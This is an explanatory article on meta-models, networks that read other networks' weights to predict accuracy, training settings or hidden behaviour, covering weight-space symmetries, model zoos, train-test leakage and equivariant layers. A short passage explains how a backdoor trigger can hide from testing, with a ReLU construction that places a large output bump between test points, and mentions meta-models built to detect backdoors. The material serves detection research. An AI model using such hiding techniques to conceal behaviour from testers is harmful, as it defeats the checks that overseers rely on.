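# Meta-models that learn from neural network weights as data

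## Treating trained networks as data

A meta-model is a neural network that takes the parameters of another neural network as input and predicts something about that network, such as how accurate it is, which data it was trained on, whether it has hidden malicious behaviour or, in the most ambitious versions, what algorithm it carries out. Research on meta-models is part of a field called weight-space learning, in which trained networks are the examples a model learns from, as photographs are in image recognition.

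Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. In the simplest kind of network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), each layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix W, adds a vector b and applies a simple function σ to every entry of the result. The next layer does the same with the output, σ(Wx + b). Each entry of that output comes from one neuron, and the layers between the input and the final output are called hidden layers. A common choice of σ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Training starts with random parameter values and adjusts them in many small steps until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. The entries of W are weights and those of b are biases, but researchers usually call both "weights".

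An architecture fixes the number and width of a network's layers, but not the values of its weights and biases. The set of all possible values is the architecture's weight space, and every trained network is one point in it. Dayan, Eitan and Maron (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks*, define the weight space of an MLP as the set of all weight matrices and bias vectors of the right shapes, which gives it one dimension per parameter. For example, an MLP that classifies handwritten digits with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons each and 10 outputs has 55,050 parameters, so it is a point in a 55,050-dimensional space.

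Training a meta-model requires many trained networks. *The Reference Matters* (2026) defines the task as learning to predict a from θ, given a collection of pairs (θ, a), where θ is a trained network's parameters and a is some attribute of that network. This is ordinary supervised learning with networks as inputs instead of images. The collection is called a model zoo, and the network being examined is called the subject network. Most meta-models have two parts. In the notation of *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an encoder φ compresses the parameters into a short vector z = φ(θ), and a second function g maps that vector to an answer, y = g(z).

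The field began with two studies in 2020. In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues trained models to estimate how well an image classifier performs. In *Classifying the classifier*, Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues trained models to recover the settings used to train a classifier. Eilertsen and colleagues cite earlier work by Ateniese and others, who had similarly inferred facts about the training data of older kinds of model, such as support vector machines. In 2025, the International Conference on Learning Representations hosted a workshop titled *Neural Network Weights as a New Data Modality*. By 2026, Han and colleagues had surveyed the field, and in July of that year the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) held a *Workshop on Weight-Space Symmetries*.

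Researchers have not settled on common terms. *Detecting Backdoors with Meta-Models* (Langosco, 2023) uses "meta-model" in the sense given above, while Eilertsen and colleagues use "meta-classifier". Some researchers also use "hypernetwork", which Han and colleagues reserve for networks that produce weights.

The field's central hypothesis, given in the abstract of an ICML talk, *Weight Space Learning*, is that trained networks occupy lower-dimensional structures within weight space, and that these structures can reveal hidden properties of individual networks. This would explain why meta-models can learn from weights even though the space has so many dimensions. Unterthiner and colleagues accordingly evaluate their predictors only on weights that training produces. With this restriction, a meta-model that does well on networks like those in its zoo may still fail on a network from somewhere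 else.

### Reading a network and running it

The usual way to learn about a network is to run it and look at the outputs. A meta-model reads the weights instead. The weights and architecture together determine the network's behaviour on every possible input, including inputs nobody thought to try, as Atkinson (2024) points out in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*. Reading the weights also requires no test data, which helps when a network comes from a public repository and its training set is undocumented. This approach suits large collections because a trained meta-model needs only one pass to process each further network. Millions of trained weight vectors now exist, according to the ICML position paper *Weight Space Should Be a First-Class Generative AI Modality*.

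Rare behaviours make the most interesting case. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image, and a tester who never happens on the trigger sees nothing wrong. Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Probes Suffice*, prove a sharp version of this for ReLU networks: for any finite set of test inputs there are two different networks, each with only three hidden neurons, that agree on all of them. The construction is easy to follow. Suppose the input is a number between 0 and 1 and the tester tries 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The network

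ReLU(x − 0.42) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.45) + ReLU(x − 0.48)

outputs exactly zero at all eleven points, but between 0.42 and 0.48 it has a bump that peaks at 0.03. Multiply the three outgoing weights by 1,000 and the peak rises to 30, while all eleven test results stay the same. More test points only force the bump to be narrower. Yet the bump's position and height are there in the parameters.

A meta-model may still fail to find them, and the result itself has limits. For networks with analytic activations (very smooth functions such as tanh), Sarangi and colleagues prove that almost any 2q + 1 inputs suffice to identify the function, where q is the number of parameters. A tanh version of the digit classifier would require 110,101 inputs, and the theorem assumes exact outputs, so the difference that distinguishes two networks could be tiny. Random testing of ReLU networks also comes with a guarantee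 that any network matching the subject network on enough random inputs is probably close to it on average, but a behaviour confined to rare inputs has little effect on that average.

Running a network often takes little compute and reveals a great deal about it, which weakens the case for using weights alone. Unterthiner and colleagues concede that checking a classifier on some held-out examples would probably be a very strong baseline for estimating its accuracy. They used only weights mainly because they hoped to learn how training shapes a network. Running a network also doesn't always require real data. Probes are inputs passed through the subject network so that its responses can serve as features, and the probes themselves can be learned. Kahana, Horwitz and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning*, found that even a plain version of this method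 worked surprisingly well.

Sarangi and colleagues also recorded the responses of the hidden layers. They ranked small image classifiers by test accuracy and scored the ranking with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect order and about 0 for a random one. Their method reached 0.965 on one standard collection, against 0.941 for the best weight-reading method in the comparison. The gap was larger when the architectures varied, at 0.940 against 0.885. A weight-reading method scored higher on one of their image-recognition benchmarks. For properties that show as clearly in a network's behaviour as accuracy does, these results favour running the network over reading its weights. Reading weights makes more sense when nobody knows which input to try, or when the question is about the weights themselves.

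General-purpose language models have recently become an alternative to meta-models. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) gave language-model agents numerical tools and the weights of other networks, and on ten reading tasks it did not allow them to run the networks. In one task, the agent had to infer from raw weights what environment a small control network had been trained in. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 0.928 across the ten tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.744. Such an agent analyzes each network from scratch and doesn't need a zoo of trained networks. A meta-model does, but it answers in a single pass, and its makers can measure its error rate on thousands of unseen networks.

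### Symmetries of weight space

Different points in weight space can stand for the same function. Take a network with one input, two hidden ReLU neurons and one output:

f(x) = 2·ReLU(3x − 1) − 4·ReLU(−2x + 5) + 1

At x = 2 the first neuron gives ReLU(5) = 5 and the second gives ReLU(1) = 1, so the output is 2·5 − 4·1 + 1 = 7. Now swap the two neurons, so that each takes its incoming weight, its bias and its outgoing weight along to its new place:

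f(x) = −4·ReLU(−2x + 5) + 2·ReLU(3x − 1) + 1

The output at x = 2 is again −4·1 + 2·5 + 1 = 7, and the two networks also give equal outputs at every other x, since their formulas differ only in the order of a sum. But the list of parameters stored on a computer changes. If the list holds the incoming weights first, then the biases, the outgoing weights and the output bias, it changes from (3, −2, −1, 5, 2, −4, 1) to (−2, 3, 5, −1, −4, 2, 1).

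This is permutation symmetry. *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2023) traces the observation to Robert Hecht-Nielsen in 1990. To reorder the neurons of a hidden layer with a permutation matrix P, one replaces W₁ with PW₁, b₁ with Pb₁ and the next layer's W₂ with W₂Pᵀ. The function stays the same because σ acts on each entry separately, so that σ(Pz) = Pσ(z), and because PᵀP is the identity. The outgoing weights must be reordered along with the neurons. Swapping the two neurons in the example without swapping their outgoing weights changes the output at x = 2 to 2·1 − 4·5 + 1 = −17.

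A hidden layer of 64 neurons has 64! possible orderings, about 1.3 × 10⁸⁹, and each hidden layer can be reordered independently. The digit classifier, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, therefore has (64!)² equivalent orderings, about 10¹⁷⁸. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) gives about 10³⁴⁹⁸ for an MLP with three layers of width 512, and about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ for ResNet50, a standard image classifier. For comparison, the paper's upper estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe is 10⁸².

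The random seed alone determines which of these orderings a training run reaches, so raw distance in weight space is a poor guide to similarity. In the two-neuron example, the distance from the original list to its swapped copy is 13.9, but the distance to a list of seven zeros, a network that always outputs zero, is only 7.7. Eilertsen and colleagues point out that in real collections, two networks trained under different settings may lie closer together than two trained under the same ones.

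ReLU networks have a second symmetry. For any positive number c, ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z), so multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the network's function unchanged. With c = 10, the first neuron of the example becomes 0.2·ReLU(30x − 10), which at x = 2 contributes 0.2·50 = 10, as before. This symmetry is continuous, and each hidden neuron has its own factor. Positive scaling fails for tanh, whereas permutation works for any σ that acts entry by entry.

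Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, prove that reordering neurons and positive scaling are the only symmetries in a broad class of smooth maps that act on the whole weight space. In individual networks, other changes to the weights can still leave the function unchanged, as *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) demonstrates. For example, a neuron in the second hidden layer never activates if its incoming weights and bias are all negative, because its inputs are outputs of other ReLU neurons and so never fall below zero. Its outgoing weights can then take any value without affecting the network's output.

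### Properties of functions and properties of weights

A meta-model can respect these symmetries by being invariant or equivariant. Here g·θ denotes the parameters θ after a reordering g of the hidden neurons. A map Ψ is invariant if Ψ(g·θ) = Ψ(θ), meaning that its output is the same for every ordering. It is equivariant if Ψ(g·θ) = g·Ψ(θ), meaning that reordering the input reorders the output in the same way. A meta-model that predicts a network's accuracy should be invariant. A meta-model that marks which weights to delete should be equivariant, so that each mark stays with its weight when the neurons are reordered.

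Invariance under reordering still leaves open whether an answer depends on the function alone. Dayan and colleagues separate properties of the function, such as test accuracy, from properties of the particular weights, such as their norm (the square root of the sum of their squares). The running example shows the difference:

| Version of the network | Parameters | Output at x = 2 | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
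| Original | (3, −2, −1, 5, 2, −4, 1) | 7 | 7.7 |
| Neurons swapped | (−2, 3, 5, −1, −4, 2, 1) | 7 | 7.7 |
| First neuron scaled by 10 | (30, −2, −10, 5, 0.2, −4, 1) | 7 | 32.3 |

All three versions compute the same function and so have the same accuracy on any task, but the norm of the third is four times as large, which cannot be determined from outputs. A meta-model that ignores positive scaling can therefore predict accuracy just as well, but it cannot predict the norm. Some facts about a network's training can be determined from its outputs, while others require the weights. For example, two training procedures that produce the same function with different weights can be distinguished only by those weights.

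### Transformers, fine-tuning and adapters

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds its results to them, and at the end the model converts a vector into probabilities for the next token. A typical layer contains an MLP, which treats every token separately, and an attention block, which moves information between tokens. If the rows of a matrix X are the token vectors, one attention head computes

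softmax(XMXᵀ)·XVO, with M = QKᵀ/√k

where Q, K, V and O are matrices of learned weights and k is the width of the head. The product XMXᵀ holds a score for every pair of tokens, softmax turns each row of scores into positive shares that add up to one, and each token then receives a mixture of the transformed vectors in those shares. Several heads work side by side, and the layer adds up their results. Attention has symmetries of its own. Only the product QKᵀ matters, so for any invertible matrix R one can replace Q by QR and K by K(R⁻¹)ᵀ without changing the output.

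Fine-tuning takes a base model, a network already trained on a large body of data, and trains it further on a smaller set. In one collection that *What Linear Probes Miss* (2026) uses, each image model was fine-tuned on 50 classes picked at random from a standard set of 100, and the meta-model has to identify those classes from the weights. Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned weights isolates what the further training changed. Fine-tunes of one base model also start with their neurons in the same order, so a given position in one usually corresponds to the same position in another, which makes permutation less of an obstacle.

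Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a fine-tuning method that trains relatively few parameters. It freezes a weight matrix W and learns an update BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide, so the new matrix is W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a full update has about 16.8 million entries, while B and A with an inner width, or rank, of 16 have 131,072 in total. This pair is a LoRA adapter, and people often share it as a small file without the base model. The adapter is a convenient input for a meta-model, though many different pairs B and A have the same product.

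## Assembling a collection of trained networks

To build a model zoo, researchers choose what will differ between the networks, train them, save checkpoints (copies of the weights at set points in training), record labels, and split the collection into training and test sets for the meta-model. *Model Zoos* (Schürholt, Taskiran and colleagues, 2022) describes each network by its dataset, architecture and training settings, including the random seed.

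A meta-model can learn to predict a property only if that property varies between networks, and it may instead rely on anything that varies with the property. Suppose every digit classifier in a collection used one optimizer (the rule for updating the weights) and every photo classifier used another. A meta-model could then identify the dataset perfectly by recognizing the optimizer. Drawing each setting independently of the others prevents this, and Unterthiner and colleagues did so for 30,000 combinations of settings per dataset.

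Another way to assemble a collection is to train networks on a grid, which covers every combination of the chosen settings. For MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Schürholt and colleagues combined four ways of initializing the weights with four activation functions. They also used two options each for the optimizer, the learning rate (the size of the update steps), weight decay (which pulls the weights towards zero) and dropout (which switches off random neurons during training). They trained each of the 256 combinations with ten seeds, producing 2,560 networks.

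### What to vary

The seed determines a network's initial weights and usually the order of its training examples. A zoo in which only the seed varies shows how much chance affects the trained networks, but those networks behave similarly. In the seed-only MNIST zoo of Schürholt and colleagues, accuracy averaged 91.1% with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. In the grid zoo with random seeds, it averaged 79.9% with a standard deviation of 30.7 points. For this reason, Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis (2026) object to seed-only zoos as benchmarks in *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks*. They argue that predicting a property from the weights then means predicting seed noise instead of real differences in function.

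Varying the training settings produces both good and bad networks and lets a meta-model learn to identify the settings. When Eilertsen and colleagues used a linear model to predict test accuracy from the settings, the initialization method had the most influence on average, followed by the activation function and the optimizer. A meta-model that appears to measure how well a network has learned may therefore only be detecting a poor initialization method. Comparing it with a predictor given only the settings helps to check for this.

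A meta-model can learn to tell what a network was trained on only if the collection includes networks trained on different datasets. But datasets also differ in difficulty, which confounds accuracy prediction. In the seed-only zoos, the small architecture averages 91.1% accuracy on MNIST but 48.7% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, so a meta-model that recognizes the dataset can already estimate accuracy fairly well. The number of classes also fixes the shape of a classifier's last layer, which can reveal the dataset without any learning.

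Architecture is harder to isolate. Pretrained vision transformers (ViTs), which cut an image into patches and treat them as tokens, exist in only a few sizes, and each size has its own pretraining recipes. A collection of downloaded ViTs would confound size with pretraining. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues avoided this by cutting smaller networks out of eight large ones, so that every size includes all eight pretraining sources. Each small network keeps the first few blocks of the large network and, within each block, the channels, attention heads and MLP units of largest magnitude.

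A fine-tuned network's weights depend mostly on its base model. In *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers*, Falk, Meynent and colleagues (2025) pretrained ten ViTs and fine-tuned each in 24 ways. The fine-tuned models ended up at an average distance of 325 from their own base model, while the base models were 2,753 apart. The optimizer also strongly affected how far the weights moved. Among fine-tuned models with more than 65% accuracy, those trained with AdamW had moved 448 on average and those trained with plain stochastic gradient descent only 3.2, so a model's distance from its base is probably enough to identify the optimizer.

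### Training, checkpoints and labels

Unterthiner and colleagues trained every network for 86 epochs (passes through the training data), whether or not it had converged, because they wanted their findings to hold for partly trained networks too. Eilertsen and colleagues ended each run when the network stopped improving and kept 20 evenly spaced checkpoints (saved copies of the weights). Schürholt and colleagues saved most of their networks 51 times, once before training and once after each of 50 epochs. Checkpoints let a meta-model learn how weights change during training, but they add far less variety than new runs do.

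Many training runs with random settings fail. In the collection of Eilertsen and colleagues, the networks' test accuracies fall into two groups, one for networks that learned and one for networks that did not. Removing the failures cut the main set from 13,000 networks to about 10,500. Keeping failures can make a meta-model look better than it is, since a network that learned nothing is probably easy to distinguish from one that works. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) uses a similarly skewed collection, so it repeats its tests on only the networks above 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% accuracy.

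The usual labels for each network are its training settings and its accuracy and loss on training and test data. Some zoos add measurements that take more work. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues, for example, recorded each network's error on corrupted images and, for one architecture, an upper bound on how much the output can change for a given change in the input.

### The main collections

The Small CNN Zoo of Unterthiner and colleagues contains convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which classify images by sliding small filters across them. Each has only 4,970 weights, so a meta-model can take all of them as input. Networks this small perform poorly, and the best reaches 56% accuracy on greyscale CIFAR-10. The Neural Weight Space dataset of Eilertsen and colleagues contains larger CNNs, 13,000 with varying architectures and 3,000 that share a single architecture.

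*Model Zoos* contains 27 zoos. Most hold small CNNs, but three hold ResNet-18s, standard image classifiers with about 11 million parameters each. Every network also has a sparsified version, in which pruning has removed many of the weights. Generating the zoos took about 30,000 CPU hours, according to *Hyper-Representations* (2024).

Transformer zoos came later. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* introduced the Small Transformer Zoo, with 62,756 checkpoints trained on MNIST and 63,796 trained to sort news articles by topic. All have the same two-block encoder, and each is labeled with its accuracy and settings. Falk and colleagues built the first zoo of vision transformers (ViTs), with 250 networks. It was also the first zoo to follow the now common sequence of pretraining and fine-tuning, but according to Kalogeropoulos and colleagues, only a small fraction of its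 networks is public.

Schürholt, Meynent and colleagues (2025), in *A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks*, instead varied the noisiness of training and the amount of data relative to network size until the zoos included underfitted, undersized, overfitted and well-generalizing networks. They labelled the networks with measures of the loss landscape, such as how steeply the loss rises around the trained weights. Ten of their twelve zoos contain vision networks, one contains 264 small GPT-2 language models, and one contains 420 networks that solve a physics equation.

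*WeightCLIP* (2026) uses 10,000 checkpoints of one CNN architecture trained on several datasets. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues (2026) trained 1,600 ResNet-18s, 728 ViTs of one size and 1,015 ViTs of varying size, along with backdoored counterparts of some of the ResNets.

| Collection | Year | Size | Parameters per network | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unterthiner and colleagues | 2020 | 119,981 networks | 4,970 | 4 image datasets |
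| Eilertsen and colleagues | 2020 | 16,000 networks, 320,000 snapshots | 20,000 to 390,000 | 5 image datasets |
| Schürholt and colleagues | 2022 | 50,360 networks, 3,844,360 states including sparsified twins | 2,464 to 11.3 million | 8 image datasets |
| *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* | 2024 | 126,552 checkpoints | Two-block transformers | Digits, news articles |
| Falk and colleagues | 2025 | 250 networks | About 22 million | ImageNet, then CIFAR-100 |
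| Schürholt and colleagues | 2025 | About 2,500 networks, over 60,000 checkpoints | 11,000 to 900 million | Images, text, physics |
| Kalogeropoulos and colleagues | 2026 | 3,343 networks without backdoors, 24,715 checkpoints | 2.0 to 85.9 million | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 |

Model zoos have tended to contain fewer networks when the networks are larger, and they include few language models. Researchers with narrower questions usually build their own collections, such as sets of LoRA adapters or transformers paired with the programs those transformers implement.

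### Leakage between training and test sets

Leakage, a common fault in machine learning, occurs when a training set contains information about the test answers that would not be available in real use. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) cites an audit by Kapoor and Narayanan that found leakage had invalidated results in 294 published papers across 17 fields. Training on near-copies of the test examples is one form of leakage, and model zoos contain many near-copies.

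A zoo of 1,000 runs with 20 checkpoints each has 20,000 files but only 1,000 independent runs. If a random 80% of the files go into the training set, each test file will have on average about 15 of the other 19 checkpoints from its run in that set, and the chance that it has none is less than one in a trillion. Neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights and similar accuracy, so a meta-model can score well by matching each test file to the nearest training file. Assigning whole runs, 800 to training and 200 to testing, prevents this. The two sets still contain 16,000 and 4,000 files, but no run appears in both.

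The number of runs also limits how precisely a test can measure performance. Suppose the meta-model answers a yes-or-no question correctly for 90% of 4,000 test files, which are checkpoints from 200 runs. If the files were independent, the standard error would be 0.5 percentage points. If the meta-model is instead either right about every checkpoint in a run or wrong about every one, the test has only 200 independent cases and the standard error is 2.1 points.

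Splitting by run can still put networks with the same settings on both sides of the split. Unterthiner and colleagues found a possible case of this in an earlier study by Jiang and others, which trained three seeds per setting and did not keep them on the same side. The study predicted the generalization gap, the difference between training and test accuracy. The gap's variance was about 10⁻⁵ between networks that differed only in seed, against 10⁻³ across the whole collection. A lookup table that identified a network's setting and returned the gap of another network with that setting would therefore explain roughly 98% of the variance without learning anything about generalization. Unterthiner and colleagues trained only one seed per setting to rule this out. Schürholt and colleagues keep all checkpoints of a run together, but do not require the ten networks with the same setting to stay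 together.

Networks can also share their initial weights. *Model Zoos* makes it possible to measure the effect, because it includes the same grid of settings once with random seeds and once with the seeds 1 to 10 repeated throughout. In the repeated version for MNIST, four initialization methods and ten seeds give only 40 starting points for 2,560 networks, so 64 networks share each one. The researchers trained linear models to predict several properties, either from the raw weights or from summary statistics of each layer:

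| Prediction on the MNIST zoos | Random seeds | Repeated seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Initialization method, from raw weights | 42.6% correct | 94.3% correct |
| Initialization method, from layer statistics | 77.6% correct | 79.8% correct |
| Accuracy, from raw weights | R² = −0.11 | R² = 0.67 |
| Accuracy, from layer statistics | R² = 0.69 | R² = 0.70 |

R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average and negative for anything worse. With repeated seeds, the raw-weight model seems to predict the initialization method almost perfectly, but much of this probably comes from recognizing 40 familiar regions of weight space. For a network with a new seed, 42.6% is the better estimate of its accuracy. The layer statistics hardly depend on the starting point, and their scores barely change between repeated and new seeds.

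A shared starting point isn't always a fault in the test. If a meta-model will only ever examine fine-tunes of one base model, then its test set should consist of fine-tunes of that model. The right split depends on which networks the meta-model will meet in use:

| Kept on one side of the split | What the test measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| All checkpoints of a run | New runs with familiar settings and data | Schürholt and colleagues |
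| All runs with the same settings | New combinations of settings | Unterthiner and colleagues, with one seed per setting |
| All networks with the same initial weights | New seeds or new base models | The random-seed zoos of Schürholt and colleagues |
| All networks of one architecture | New architectures or sizes | Kalogeropoulos and colleagues |
| All networks trained on one dataset | Networks trained on unfamiliar data | Unterthiner and colleagues, in their transfer tests |

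For the ViTs of varying size, Kalogeropoulos and colleagues divided the runs of 53 architectures between training, validation and test sets. They kept six further architectures of familiar size for a second test and the nine largest for a third. All eight pretrained parents are equally represented in every set, so a drop in performance between the tests suggests an effect of architecture or size. It also means that no test covers a new pretrained parent.

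Splitting by starting point also requires an accurate record of each network's starting point. PolyPythias is a set of small language models, some of which supposedly differ from the original only in their initial weights and others only in the order of the training data. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) checked this using padding rows of the embedding matrix (the table that turns tokens into vectors), which correspond to nothing in the training data. Training data cannot change those rows, so they still hold their initial values in the earliest checkpoints. The paper found that both groups shared their initial weights with the original, including the models that were supposed to have different ones.

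### How size and composition affect results

Falk, Schürholt and Borth (2025), in *The Impact of Model Zoo Size and Composition on Weight Space Learning*, tested which networks a model zoo should contain. They used SANE, a meta-model that compresses a network's weights into a short code and can turn new codes into weights. They measured the accuracy of the ResNet-18s that SANE generated, without further training, and averaged it over five image datasets. The average was 23.3% when SANE learned from 100 networks trained on CIFAR-10, 16.4% when it learned from 100 networks trained on CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes), and 49.5% when it learned from both groups.

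The combined zoo was also twice as large. Enlarging the single-dataset zoos to the same size raised their scores considerably, but the scores remained well below the combined zoo's. Further experiments used 50 to 300 networks from one, two or three datasets. Adding networks from a single dataset stopped helping sooner than adding networks from several. Spreading a small number of networks over more datasets made the results worse, apparently because the harder datasets then had too few examples.

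These experiments measure the quality of generated weights. The results support collecting networks from several datasets once there are enough from each, but the numbers shouldn't be applied to property prediction. A generator has to get every layer approximately right, whereas an accuracy predictor may need only a few statistics.

### Networks from public hubs

Public repositories offer far more networks than any laboratory could train, but many are poorly labelled. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) counted 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest repository. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half of the models there have no model card, the page meant to describe a model. Uploaders name the model theirs derives from in fewer than 30% of cases, and give an accuracy, which they measured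 themselves, in fewer than 15%. Tens of thousands of models have learned the classes of ImageNet, a large photo collection. These classes include "peacock", but a search for that word returns fewer than 100 models.

In *Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs*, Falk, Schürholt and colleagues (2025) tried using public models instead of a curated zoo. They searched Hugging Face for four kinds of vision model, found 22,055 models, and checked them until 2,000 had passed for training and 200 for validation. They rejected models that had missing weights or damaged files, or that required running the uploader's own code. The collection has 171 billion weights. The names of 31.4% of the models don't indicate the architecture, and half of the collection has no information about the training data.

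A version of SANE adapted to this mixture generated better ResNet-18s than versions trained on curated zoos for every dataset tested except CIFAR-10. Surprisingly, training on the 360 ResNets alone produced ResNet-18s with only 10.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about what guessing achieves. Training on 2,000 ViTs gave 31.4%, and training on 2,000 models of all kinds gave 40.7%. The researchers attribute this to the amount of data, since the ResNets supplied about 35 million weight tokens (short slices of a network's weights) and the full mixture about 740 million. They acknowledge that their 2,000 models may not be representative of the hub.

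They conclude that curated zoos are not essential, but Schürholt and colleagues, in their work on phase transitions, call hub models unsuitable for research on populations because their training is so poorly documented. Both can be right, because SANE learns by reconstructing weights, which requires no labels, whereas a meta-model that predicts how a network was trained needs thousands of examples labelled with that information, which most hub models lack. The position paper *Weight Space Should Be a First-Class Generative AI Modality* therefore calls for curated zoos that record training recipes, provenance, licences and dataset lineage.

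Unknown family relations also make hub models difficult to split into training and test sets. A hub contains fine-tunes, merges of several models, and quantized copies, which store the same weights with fewer digits. Horwitz and colleagues examined a family of 17,500 models descended from the language model Mistral-7B, only 300 of which had scores on a particular truthfulness test. The average score of a model's nearest relatives predicted its own score surprisingly well. With a random split, a meta-model could also predict scores by recognizing families.

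Researchers can try to recover the families from the weights, as *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) did for a graph of more than 500 models. But when Falk and colleagues applied the method to their ViTs, it worked only in the easiest case, where the descendants were successive checkpoints of one run. It reached an F1 score of 0.82 there (a score of 1 means that it found every parent-child link and no false ones). The score fell to 0.09 when the descendants differed in seed and to 0 when they differed in optimizer. Accuracy stayed above 98% throughout because nearly all pairs of models are unrelated, and the method correctly left them unlinked. However, a clean split requires only knowing which models belong together, not the full family tree. Grouping the models by distance would probably work in this zoo, because the fine-tunes lie much closer to their own base model than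 the base models lie to one another.

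## Building meta-models that respect the reordering of neurons

A meta-model that takes a raw list of weights as input has to learn, from examples, that reordered lists can represent the same function. Equivariant meta-models have this symmetry built in. They stack equivariant layers, with an entrywise function such as ReLU between them, and end with an averaging step when the output should be invariant. If reordering the input of each layer reorders its output in the same way, the same is true of the whole stack. The main task is therefore to find linear layers that are equivariant.

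### One weight matrix

The simplest case is a single matrix X whose rows and columns can be reordered independently. Hartford, Graham and colleagues (2018) studied this case in *Deep Models of Interactions Across Sets* for tables of film ratings, where the order of users and films is arbitrary.

A linear layer computes each entry of its output Y as a weighted sum of all the entries of its input X. If X and Y are 2 by 2 matrices, this takes 16 coefficients, one for each pair of an output entry and an input entry. Suppose the coefficient of X₁₂ in Y₁₁ is q. Swapping the two columns of X moves the number in X₁₂ to X₁₁, and equivariance then requires the number in Y₁₁ to move to Y₁₂. So the coefficient of X₁₁ in Y₁₂ must also be q. Swapping the rows instead shows that the coefficient of X₂₂ in Y₂₁ is q, and swapping both rows and columns shows the same for X₂₁ in Y₂₂. In all four cases, the input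 entry is in the same row as the output entry but in the other column.

The argument works for a matrix of any size. Reordering rows and columns can carry a pair of positions to any other pair with the same relation, but it cannot change the relation. Two positions are either identical, in the same row, in the same column, or in different rows and columns, so only four coefficients are free:

| | X₁₁ | X₁₂ | X₂₁ | X₂₂ |
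|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y₁₁ | p | q | r | s |
| Y₁₂ | q | p | s | r |
| Y₂₁ | r | s | p | q |
| Y₂₂ | s | r | q | p |

The same layer can be written with averages:

Yₙₘ = a·Xₙₘ + b·(mean of row n) + c·(mean of column m) + d·(mean of all entries)

For example, let X have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 6). Its row means are 1.5 and 4.5, its column means are 2 and 4, and its overall mean is 3. With a = 1, b = 2, c = −1 and d = 1, the first output entry is 1 + 2·1.5 − 2 + 3 = 5, and the full output has the rows (5, 4) and (13, 14). Swapping the rows of X swaps the row means and leaves the other means unchanged, so the output rows also swap, to (13, 14) and (5, 4). In the table, these values of a, b, c and d correspond to p = 1.75, q = 1.25, r = −0.25 and s = 0.25.

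Hartford and colleagues prove that every equivariant linear layer has this form, apart from an optional constant added to every entry. For a 64 by 64 matrix, the number of coefficients falls from 16.8 million to four. A layer with only four coefficients could learn very little, so in practice each entry holds a vector of features, called channels. The coefficients a, b, c and d then become small matrices that mix the channels. With 32 channels in and 32 out, the layer has 4,096 coefficients, however large X is.

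### Neighbouring layers

A network's weight matrices cannot be reordered independently, because a hidden neuron's incoming weights (a row of one matrix) and outgoing weights (a column of the next) must move together. In the two-neuron network used earlier, the incoming weights are 3 and −2 and the outgoing weights are 2 and −4. Where both neurons are active, the network's slope is 3·2 + (−2)·(−4) = 14. Swapping only the outgoing weights changes it to 3·(−4) + (−2)·2 = −16. A meta-model with a separate four-term layer for each matrix could not distinguish these two networks, because the row, column and overall means would be the same apart from their order.

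The shared permutation allows additional terms. Let Wᵢ be the matrix that connects layer i − 1 to layer i, so that its entry in row j and column k is the weight from neuron k to neuron j. The new value of this entry can depend on:

- its old value
- the mean of neuron j's incoming weights and the mean of its outgoing weights
- the mean of neuron k's incoming weights and the mean of its outgoing weights
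- the overall mean of every weight matrix in the network

The mean of neuron j's outgoing weights comes from the next matrix, and the mean of neuron k's incoming weights comes from the previous one. In the example, the update of the incoming weight 3 can now use the outgoing weight 2 of the same neuron, instead of only the average of 2 and −4. Biases add similar terms.

*Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals* (Zhou, Yang et al., 2023) derives this layer and proves that it includes every equivariant linear map, assuming that input and output neurons can be reordered too. For the three weight matrices of the digit classifier described earlier, the layer has 22 coefficients per pair of channels if biases are left out, while an unrestricted linear layer would have about 3 billion.

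### Deep Weight Space networks and Neural Functional Networks

But input and output neurons have fixed roles. In the digit classifier, each input is a particular pixel and each output is a particular digit, so reordering them changes the function. Navon and colleagues accounted for this in Deep Weight Space networks (DWS), the first meta-models based on a complete description of the equivariant linear layers. A DWS layer is a large matrix divided into blocks, one for each pair of weight matrices or bias vectors in the subject network. Each block averages over neurons that can be reordered, copies results back to them, and uses an ordinary dense layer for inputs and outputs.

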